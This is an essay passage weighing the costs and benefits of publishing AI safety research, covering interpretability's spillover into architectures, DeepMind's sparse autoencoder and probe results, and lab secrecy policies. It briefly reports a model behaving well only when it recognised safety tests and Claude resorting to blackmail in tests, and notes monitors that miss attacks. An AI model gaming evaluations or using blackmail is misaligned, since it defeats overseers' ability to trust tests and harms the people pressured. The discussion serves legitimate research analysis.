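In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the research on induction heads to find out. They gave small models two artificial tasks, citing the Anthropic paper's argument that the skills these tasks test explain most of what transformers learn from context. In the induction task, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then had to give the number paired with one of the letters.

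| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D, a state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The two older designs were poor at recalling what came after a particular event and at comparing distant parts of the text. Fu and colleagues built H3 to do both. Part of each H3 layer keeps a short record of the latest tokens, and another part can hold information for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies signals, which lets it store a "3" that comes right after a "b" and output it when another "b" appears. On ordinary web text, H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The better of the older designs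 was 3.4 points behind.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder, with more symbols and much longer sequences. Their design, Hyena, matched a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20% less training compute. They thanked the researchers who had studied how transformers work internally, and wrote that their own work "would not have been possible without" such research. Hobbhahn and Chan report that both teams confirmed the influence.

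So published work does link the induction-heads paper to H3, but how much the paper contributed is less clear. Fu and colleagues also took much of H3's structure from linear attention, an earlier attempt at a transformer that needs less computation. Researchers had used associative recall as a test since at least 2016, so they could have found part of the weakness without Anthropic's help. But the older designs scored 78% and 86% on that task, which researchers might have seen as a minor flaw, while one of them did hardly better than guessing on the induction task.

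The artificial tasks also predicted performance on real text imperfectly. Gated State Spaces did much worse than S4D on both tasks but slightly better on web text. When Fu and colleagues added two ordinary attention layers to each design, H3 scored 19.6 and Gated State Spaces 19.8 (lower is better), so H3's advantage nearly disappeared. Both mixed models beat the transformer, which scored 20.6. A developer willing to use a mixed model could therefore have had most of the benefit without the new H3 layer.

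The speed-up from Hyena would have been small even if everyone had adopted it. Its 20% saving in compute is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much compute. That is about 1% of the total progress in algorithms and compute between 2012 and 2023, so getting the design six months early would have moved the field forward by less than two days. This assumes that the saving would have held up in much larger models, which the experiments didn't test. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as attention on very long texts, so the estimate could be too low for products that process such texts.

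### What happened to these designs

In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the advances credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much, although a single such advance could have a very large effect. The post also expresses doubt that H3 or Hyena would shorten timelines much, but treats the risk of publishing as more serious because of them.

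Later work on state-space models weakens Chan's answer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, traces a line of development from H3 to Mamba, a more successful state-space design released at the end of 2023. Tri Dao co-wrote both papers. Mamba's designers replaced H3's fixed way of mixing information with one that depends on the text, and they again used an induction-heads task to test Mamba. The survey also says that later code descends directly from H3's code for running efficiently on AI chips. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

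So a safety finding now has a distant but traceable connection to commercial products. But state-space models were already improving before the induction-heads paper, and Mamba's designers added much of their own. The connection shows that the finding was useful, but not how many months it saved.

### Newer safety methods in training

The argument about ChatGPT also predates reasoning models such as o1 and R1, which depend on reinforcement learning too, though often without human preferences. Christiano recalls that OpenAI's early work on human feedback required a lot of new infrastructure for training language models. That probably gave the company useful practice, which would make the method's total effect on capabilities larger than its effect on ChatGPT alone. DeepSeek's success suggests that other developers could also learn to train language models with reinforcement learning fairly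 quickly.

Researchers have also started to use interpretability in training. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside language models that corresponded to traits such as flattery and making things up. They could stop a model from developing one of these traits by adding its pattern during training, with little loss of general ability in their tests. This resembles what the honesty team wanted, and a company could use it to make a more reliable product.

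This is an example of the first of Hobbhahn and Chan's three routes, a direct improvement to a model. They could not find an example in 2023. The improvement is narrow, though, and the published experiments used small open models. The experiments show that a developer can now take an interpretability method from a paper and use it in a training run, but the only new capability they demonstrate in the resulting model is inventing fewer answers.

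## What safety research loses when results are withheld

Withholding a safety result keeps it from other safety researchers as well as from rival developers. If the honesty team doesn't publish its notes, no company can use them to build a better product, but outside researchers also can't point out a bug in the scoring code.

### What other people do with a safety result

Outside readers find mistakes, which matters most in the kind of safety work Chan described, where researchers have no score to show that an idea is wrong. Readers who don't share the authors' assumptions are better at finding them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which funders, researchers and company staff often share social circles, and in which outside specialists complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods. It also reports a warning that studies of scheming AI could repeat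 the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago, when researchers' hopes biased their observations.

Posting a result online doesn't guarantee this kind of criticism. Much safety research appears first on LessWrong, where many readers belong to the community that produced it. Academic reviewers come from a wider group, but they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. He and Chan argue in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that interpretability suits academic venues unusually well, because it is less speculative than other safety work and overlaps with established fields.

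Other developers can also adopt a protection once they know how it works. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small detectors that use a model's internal activity to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind now uses such probes in Gemini, and the team wrote the paper as a case study for other developers. The best probe did about as well as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of requests to Flash reduced errors further, although the error bars were wide.

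A competitor that copies the probes gets a safer product and very little that would make its model more capable, so publishing the paper seems to advance safety more than capabilities. But attackers can read the paper too, and the probes do little to stop people who keep adjusting an attack until it works.

Newcomers need published work to learn from and publications of their own that others can judge. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, told Transformer that strangers take far more effort to vet than people he already knows. If researchers kept most work private, newcomers would have less to show and employers would rely even more on connections. A junior member of the honesty team, for example, would leave after three months with nothing to show an employer.

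Governments and the public also depend on what companies publish, because outsiders often can't run the same tests. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides. If so, a government that relied on OpenAI's publications would get an overly optimistic picture of AI.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

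In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a detailed account of its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a safety tool it had spent much of 2024 on.

As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for one concept, apparently because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

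**activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ**

Each *d* is a pattern of activity, and each *z* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training pushes most of the *z*'s to zero. Researchers hoped each dictionary entry, or latent, would match a concept a person could name, such as legal language. They might then see which concepts a model was using and catch it planning to deceive someone.

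Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the dictionary against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the model Gemma 2. They compared SAE-based detectors with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) that the detectors hadn't seen. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental details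 of the training examples.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Almost perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the activations | 0.048 lower than on the activations |

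The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. With a drop of 0.048, the detector gets about one pair in 20 wrong instead of one in 1,000. This suggests that the SAE had lost information the probe needed. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the single latent's gap.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples turned out to contain questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe as well.

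Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other subjects, such as what changes between two versions of a model. They did not call SAEs useless, and they noted that fixable flaws are hard to tell from fundamental ones.

### How other researchers responded

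Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test revealed little about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector than a linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors work better on unfamiliar examples when they use only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. A fairer test, in his view, would let people inspect the latents and choose which ones the detector should ignore.

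One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the change of direction didn't rest on this experiment alone. Other practical tests had also failed, and SAEs had known defects, such as missing concepts. The researcher also argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding tasks where they beat simple methods shouldn't have been so hard. These are reasonable grounds for changing a team's priorities, but Marks's objection still limits what the detector results show about SAEs. Readers could distinguish the case for changing priorities from the evidence about SAEs only because the team had published its set-up along with its conclusion.

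*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It tested SAE probes on many datasets, and they rarely performed best. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described these results as substantially more negative than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier. Anyone who had read only the earlier post would have thought too highly of the method.

Another commenter on the DeepMind report recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes were very good at classification, although the probes mostly relied on accidental patterns. The result was only one figure in a longer paper, and the commenter now thought it should have been more prominent. A clearer write-up might have led SAE researchers to compare their detectors with simple probes sooner.

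The most serious problem emerged in February 2026, when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The paper cites the DeepMind report among the results that raised doubts about SAEs. The researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns so that they could check an SAE's dictionary against the right answers. In the more realistic of two settings, SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the patterns, and the fourth found 43%.

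They also trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. If the usual scores measured real understanding, these versions should have done much worse:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for variation in the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Having latents that people can describe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Picking out a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
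| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random SAEs still learned something. In one version, each pattern could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. But Korznikov and colleagues had good reason to conclude that high scores on these measures don't show that an SAE has found a model's real concepts. The benchmarks SAE researchers had been using all along had not revealed this problem.

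In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that the team would have learned much faster in 2024 if it had tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks instead of improving their technical scores. It still recommended SAEs for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of this approach, argued that comparing every method with simple baselines rewards work that beats them, whether or not it explains anything.

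Researchers kept using SAEs. In December 2025 the same DeepMind team released a large collection of them for its newer Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team was responding to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

The March report probably didn't speed up capabilities much. Linear probes date from 2016, and detecting harmful requests doesn't make a model better at anything else. But safety researchers learned from the report that linear probes had outperformed a more resource-intensive tool at a task they cared about. Nobody has counted how many projects changed as a result, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

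### When somebody relies on a protection that doesn't work

If a method for speeding up training doesn't work, the developer will notice that training is no faster and will lose the time it spent. But the developer may not notice that a protection doesn't work until someone gets hurt.

Suppose a company believes that a monitor catches 99% of dangerous requests. The monitor's inventors later find that it catches only 60% of those written in a new style, but they tell nobody. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests in that style, the company expects ten to get through, but 400 do. Because it trusted the monitor, the company may also have released a more dangerous model than it otherwise would have.

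Unpublished failures can make a useless protection look good even if nobody hides anything on purpose. If ten teams test a detector that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a lucky success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In that case, if only successful teams publish, the public record will contain at least one success and no failures.

DeepMind's work on probes shows how a good result can mislead developers if later failures are withheld. The linear probe in the March 2025 report was almost perfect. Ten months later, Kramár and colleagues reported that probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones, which real users often send. The researchers designed new probes for long prompts, but warned that jailbreaks and long conversations remained a problem. A developer that had read only the first report could have installed a probe that missed attacks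 in a long document.

Safety tests can fail in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing pre-release tests. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers weakened that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. That figure is uncertain because the change may have had other effects on the model. But a regulator who saw only the original result would have trusted tests that Anthropic knew were unreliable.

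*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum essay, gives an example from the car industry. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine while someone was driving, which also disabled the airbags. It recalled the cars about ten years later and paid compensation for 124 deaths. Drivers had been relying on airbags that only the company knew might not work. A research team with a disappointing experiment knows much less for certain than General Motors did, but its duty to warn grows once others start using the method.

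The team can give such a warning without publishing everything. To stop a developer from relying on the honesty method, it would have to name the method and report that it didn't reduce bluffing. The team could leave out its code and its ideas for a better version to give rivals less help, but readers would then find it harder to check whether the method had been wrongly dismissed.

### Registering experiments before running them

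*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a way to get more failures published. The honesty team would submit its plan before training anything, including its method and how it would measure bluffing. Reviewers would judge the plan, and a journal linked to the database would promise to publish the outcome whatever it was. The team could then no longer quietly drop the project if the results were disappointing. In the psychology comparison that Lee cites, papers accepted this way reported positive results less than half as often as ordinary papers.

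A register would also show researchers what others had already tried. According to the post, AI systems might eventually combine thousands of small studies to predict how a new model will behave, but this would work badly if most of the failed studies were missing.

But the post lists several problems with such a register. Readers learn almost nothing from a failure unless they trust the people who ran the experiment, so each submission needs a competent reviewer, who may have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some work out of the register. Teams might also have committed to publishing a result that turned out to be dangerous, and if they withdrew it, the missing entry would be a clue to what they had found. A beginner could even use gaps in the register to find the dangerous topics. The author partly discounts this last worry, because it would also apply to any clear overview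 of the field.

Shared records could also lead everyone to pursue the same research, because people who read what others are doing may build on it instead of trying something different. But a register could also keep people from all starting with the same bad idea. In the example of the five laboratories with identical tastes, sharing failures helped only if the laboratories then chose different ideas.

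The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that researchers can crowd into one approach even without a register of failed results. If Smith and colleagues are right that the field overinvested in SAEs, it did so when successes were easy to find and failures were scattered. An earlier record of those failures could have spread researchers across more approaches, but it could also have driven them all away from SAEs before anyone found out what SAEs are good for.

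The post concludes that a full register probably isn't worth setting up. Besides the small grants mentioned earlier, it suggests that respected researchers publicly encourage others to publish failures. Google DeepMind's team took another low-effort approach in 2024, when it began posting collections of short notes, including replications and negative results, that didn't meet its standard for a paper. LessWrong's editors chose the March 2025 report, another such collection, for special promotion, partly because it reported negative results. This gave the team some of the credit that researchers rarely get for failures.

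### Why companies keep safety results private

*On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees of large AI developers. Its author is confident that these companies keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and thinks most of it probably has an innocent explanation.

Some of the possible motives are commercial:

- A company that is known for having the safest model loses that advantage if competitors can copy its methods.
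- A safer model is often a better product, as the honesty team's would have been.
- If governments tighten the rules, a company with unpublished safety methods can comply before its competitors.
- A company may not want to reveal a protection that it considers too expensive to use, because people would ask why it isn't using it.
- Publishing a problem without a solution looks bad. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that such papers were much harder to get approved.

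Safety results also go unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Writing a good paper takes time, and a company may want its researchers to protect the next model first. Some useful safety work is engineering that nobody thinks is worth a paper.

There are also cautious reasons for withholding results, which the author accepts. Details of a successful jailbreak could help criminals while the model is still in use, a finding might help others build more powerful models, and a preliminary result could cause a false alarm. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI may learn to misbehave, although the author doubts that this risk outweighs the benefits of publishing.

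Caution and commercial interest can both lead a company to withhold a result. A company that finds a safety method with a capabilities benefit can say publishing it would be dangerous, and then use it in its own products. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether the company would share the result privately with safety researchers at other companies. A company motivated only by caution might agree if it trusted them, but one protecting its lead would not.

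The employees' accounts conflict. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, who works there, said that OpenAI had published most of its research on the most serious risks, though he warned that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Another former employee, Steven Adler, described resistance to several such publications. Two Anthropic researchers told the author that staff there were largely free to publish but had to weigh the effort of doing so. These few recollections, some of them anonymous, can't establish how much research any company withholds.

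The evidence of commercial motives is clearer for self-driving cars. In a 2025 study that the essay cites, people in that industry said their companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. Car buyers care about their own safety, but a commenter pointed out that a company buying AI services has little reason to pay extra for a lower risk of global catastrophe, since nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Developers would therefore be more likely to hoard methods that prevent everyday failures than methods that only prevent catastrophes. Many methods, including honesty training, might prevent both.

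Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. Another commenter noted that when Anthropic reported tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, many news articles attacked Claude, although competitors' models might have done the same. A company that kept similar results private would have avoided the bad press.

Withholding safety results slows safety research because developers duplicate each other's work. It might also have some benefits, since developers that can't copy each other's protections each have to build their own safety team, which may understand its methods better and leaves fewer people for capabilities work. But a developer that doesn't want a safety team can release a less safe model instead.

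### Whether fear of helping capabilities stops people from thinking

Researchers may never start a project if they expect their company to block the paper. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process focused on how papers might look to the public, and that this shaped the work people were willing to take on. Because these projects never produce a paper, their loss is harder to see than when a company withholds a finished one.

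Fear of speeding up AI can have the same effect without any company rule. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a forum essay, claims that this fear was paralysing alignment researchers, and that the quality of their work fell because they avoided promising topics and didn't speak freely even to each other. The author argues that working out how to build an aligned general intelligence requires learning a lot about how to build one at all, so a researcher who avoids every idea with implications for capabilities will avoid the ideas most likely to matter.

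In the comments, the author adds a psychological explanation: people fear making things worse more than they hope to make things better, so they believe a vague story about how a paper could do harm but doubt an equally vague story about how it could help. The essay quotes cautious researchers but includes no measurements, so it shows that some people gave this advice, but not how many projects it stopped or how much time the caution gained.

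One commenter objects that the essay treats not publishing an idea as not thinking about it. The commenter argues that a researcher with an important idea can keep working on it privately. If the idea is correct and necessary for building advanced AI, somebody else will eventually publish it, and the researcher can then discuss the safety work that depends on it. The commenter regularly withholds ideas this way, deciding case by case, and finds it stressful because there is no way to know whether the decisions were right.

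Researchers can keep thinking about an idea without publishing it, but working in private has drawbacks. Everyone else starts the safety work that depends on the idea later, and this delay matters more if the work has to be done in sequence, as Leake believes. A researcher working alone also has nobody else to catch mistakes. Sharing the idea with a few trusted colleagues helps with both problems, but they probably already think in much the same way as the researcher.

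## How laboratories and institutes restrict publication

Researchers often find it uncomfortable to decide case by case which ideas to withhold, and they usually have to do it alone. Some organisations have replaced these decisions with a rule. The rules differ in what must be withheld, for how long and from whom, and each has different problems.

### Five rules and how they fail

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, break a release down into what is released, when, and to whom. A laboratory can restrict one of these and leave the others open. It can also keep results internal by default, so that anyone who wants to release one has to make a case for it.

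| Rule | Who decides | What stays back | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | The authors | Nothing, in principle | Rivals and criminals get it too, and nobody can take it back |
| Delay | Managers or reviewers | Everything, until a set date | Someone else finds the result first, or the delay outlasts the reason for it |
| Publish the finding without the recipe | The authors or their employer | Settings, data, code or the model | Rivals learn that the goal is reachable, and outsiders can't check the claim |
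| Share within a trusted group | A project leader or coordinator | Everything, from people off the list | Somebody talks, or the members all have the same blind spots |
| Keep internal by default | Whoever can approve a release | Everything nobody has argued for | Harmless and useful work stays hidden along with the rest |

Whittlestone and Ovadya note that few researchers release a system that others can run as is, and that papers often leave out the models, data and code that would make replication easy, usually for practical or commercial reasons.

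Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that researchers mostly accept such restrictions. In autumn 2019 they surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences. Of those asked, 84% thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. A majority (59%) also wanted institutions to discuss the ethics of publishing a risky paper before it goes out. Only 17% of the people they contacted replied. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so opinion inside companies may have changed since.

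Computer security researchers often delay publication. When they find a flaw, they tell the software's maker first and publish once there has been time to fix it, so the delay lasts until the danger has passed. With a cheaper way to train models, there is nothing to fix, so delaying publication only postpones the speed-up in AI capabilities. That helps safety only if somebody uses the extra time.

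The group behind Face2Face, a system that transfers one person's facial expressions to a video of another, described its work without releasing the code, according to *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019). Withholding the code makes the system harder to copy, but people still learn that such a system is possible. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, point out that this knowledge can do harm even if nobody uses the technology, because someone caught on film can claim that the recording is fake.

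Outsiders can also take part in deciding what to publish. The NeurIPS conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after consulting ethics advisers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends panels of outside experts and a record of papers that reviewers turned down as too risky. It also suggests that publishers could require authors to include all the negative results that led to a positive one. If failed ideas help advance capabilities, these proposals work against each other, because rivals can use a full list of failed attempts to avoid repeating them.

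### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In a November 2018 strategy update, Soares and his colleagues explained the reasons for MIRI's new publication policy (MIRI, 2018). Staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was working on what it called deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Mathematicians in 1700 were confused about infinity in much the way a ten-year-old is today, but later mathematicians resolved the confusion and could then teach others. MIRI hoped to do the same for questions such as what it means for a system to aim at something.

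It is very hard to predict what such an insight will lead to. MIRI compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make any calculation faster. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can.

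MIRI would want everybody to have a theory of alignment that resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing one that resembled probability theory might help capabilities researchers five or ten years later. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. It acknowledged that this worry matters less if dangerous AI is close, since a deep insight would then have little time to affect capabilities research.

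Worrying about the danger had also been slowing the researchers down. Some had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose implications they hadn't yet examined. They reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out. The new rule let them share an idea with a colleague first and assess its danger later, before telling anyone outside.

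*I Would Have Solved Alignment* describes much the same fear. Its author wants researchers to be less afraid, whereas MIRI wanted to give them somewhere private to think. Both accounts rely on researchers' self-reports, and MIRI offered no comparison of open and private research.

Several of MIRI's reasons for restricting publication had nothing to do with danger. Writing for outsiders takes time, and the institute felt it was in a hurry. It also doubted that anyone would benefit from its half-formed thoughts. It compared them to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages that most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

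MIRI expected substantial costs:

- It would have more trouble attracting and judging new researchers.
- Other researchers would not get its insights in time to use them.
- Visitors and outside scientists would see less of the work and so give less useful feedback.
- Donors would have less evidence that the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

It planned to reduce the first drawback and wasn't very worried about the second, but it expected the others to apply in full. It still thought the policy would speed up its research overall.

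Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the group's decision to withhold research was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It has generated very little, because an institute that doesn't publish its work also hides most of what anyone would need to judge the policy. The public evidence is mainly people's recollections.

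### What people said about the policy later

A researcher who worked on a team with Soares later explained why the team kept its ideas even from other alignment researchers. Soares in particular believed that his and Yudkowsky's way of thinking was useful for capabilities as well as alignment. The concern was that it might spread through the alignment community and reach OpenAI if the team talked freely. Looking back, the researcher thought the team hadn't had enough evidence for this and should have shared more.

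The researcher also put rough numbers on the danger, which comes to:

**chance of harm ≈ chance that the way of thinking is useful × chance that it spreads**

The researcher now put the first factor at 15%. The second factor was 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. The chance of harm is the product of the two, so talking would raise it from about 2% to 7.5%. Earlier, the researcher would have put the first factor at 45%, and talking would then have raised the chance of harm from about 7% to 22.5%.

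So the added risk of talking had fallen from about 16 percentage points to about five. At the higher figure, a team with only a small chance of solving anything could easily do more harm than good. But the researcher admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance, and an error of that size could have made either policy seem justified.

Soares replied that most ideas don't work, and that thinking he might have one that could speed up capabilities was very different from being confident in it. He also said that the team's leader, not he, decided what the team should keep confidential, although perhaps not every member knew this. Those who didn't may have kept quiet about things their leader would have let them share.

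A forum critic complained that Yudkowsky had labelled some of MIRI's papers as failures but that, as far as the critic knew, nobody at the institute had explained in detail what it had tried and why it hadn't worked. Other researchers therefore couldn't check MIRI's conclusions or learn from its mistakes, according to the critic.

The critic also suspected that people with strange ideas might keep them to themselves because they assume MIRI has already tried them in secret and given up. An unreported failure, or even one that never happened, could then put others off. There would be no published claim to correct, as there is when a paper wrongly reports a dead end.

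In 2025 a MIRI employee responded to a request for a list of the institute's projects and their costs. The employee thought people slightly overestimated how much fear of speeding up AI explained MIRI's silence. That fear had led MIRI to become closed by default years earlier, but the employee said it published no complete list of its outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try many unlikely things without justifying each one. One example was a large research push in 2020 and 2021, which the employee considered the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

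This fits the 2018 document, in which saving time was already a major reason for not publishing. It also means the public can't tell how much of MIRI's unpublished work is dangerous, how much failed, and how much nobody found time to write up.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is more detailed. The alignment company, which has roots in the open-source group EleutherAI, wanted to keep its staff from accidentally helping others build general AI sooner. It gave every project one of three levels:

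- *Secret:* only named individuals may know, and a written list records who they are.
- *Private:* only certain groups may know, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation. Nobody may post the information online or put it in a paper.
- *Public:* anyone may know, and the company assumes that it can never take the information back.

Conjecture didn't want to trust every employee with every secret, because a leak becomes more likely as more people know. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. With five people at 95%, it would be 77%. The calculation assumes that people act independently, so it overstates the risk if careful people set an example and understates it if one leak encourages others.

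At Conjecture, an "infohazard coordinator", initially the company's head, Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. For a secret project to become private, all its members and the coordinator must agree. For it to become public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Because it is much easier to make a project secret than to make it public, secrets will tend to accumulate.

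Conjecture's policy covers more than new methods. Its list of presumed hazards includes revealing the company's interest in using a published technique to train networks faster. By that standard, a report that Conjecture had tried such a technique without success would also be a hazard, because it would reveal that interest.

Staff should share secret and private information aloud rather than in writing where possible. That makes accidental leaks less likely, but it also leaves a less complete record of what has already failed. The Amazon agents repeated failures recorded in their written instructions, and people who rely on memory may do no better.

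Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior manager, loses their job, but people who make honest mistakes do not. The document mostly describes a procedure. It gives a short list of examples of what is dangerous and otherwise leaves the project leader and the coordinator to decide.

Secrets can also leak from a trusted group without anyone breaking a promise. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* describes someone who hears a secret and, half-consciously influenced by it, moves towards a certain line of research. That person works out the same idea, believes they discovered it independently, and feels free to share it.

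### OpenAI's early promise to publish less

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. The first major case was GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper and a smaller version but held back the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam cheaply. It released the full model about eight months later.

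Whittlestone and Ovadya report that some researchers welcomed the decision to delay GPT-2's release, but many prominent ones criticised it. Zachary Lipton, for example, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements to different beliefs about how large the risk is, whether withholding will work, and how dangerous future systems will be. Someone who thought GPT-2 was harmless could still support the delay as practice for a more dangerous model.

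The staged release slowed the spread of a finished model but did little to hide how OpenAI had built it. When the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did nearly the opposite. It let anyone use the model through its service but didn't disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition as well as safety.

### What the large companies hold back now

Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that after ChatGPT's release, the leading companies asked employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. The companies still published a lot, but less of it revealed how their best models worked. Practice varied between companies. In one week of February 2024, Meta published the new AI framework V-JEPA, Google DeepMind released its Gemini 1.5 model, and OpenAI only previewed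 its video generator Sora.

The most detailed account of a company's rules dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers could hold papers back for up to six months and blocked some entirely, including papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

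Google had reason to regret its earlier openness. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that Google researchers invented the transformer, but the company was slow to profit from it. The transformer saved more compute than any other improvement that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

DeepMind still published failures under the stricter rules. Its interpretability team had posted disappointing results with sparse autoencoders the month before, but these are a research tool that nobody sells. A paper showing that Gemini does badly at something customers pay for seems to have been much harder to publish.

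Chinese developers have often been more open about methods. DeepSeek described its failed attempts at training a reasoning model, and Moonshot and MiniMax explained what went wrong as they scaled up their designs. These companies also let people download models, but they withhold some details, such as the mix of data they train on. The data mix may be a valuable secret, since Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better training recipes, at least in small models.

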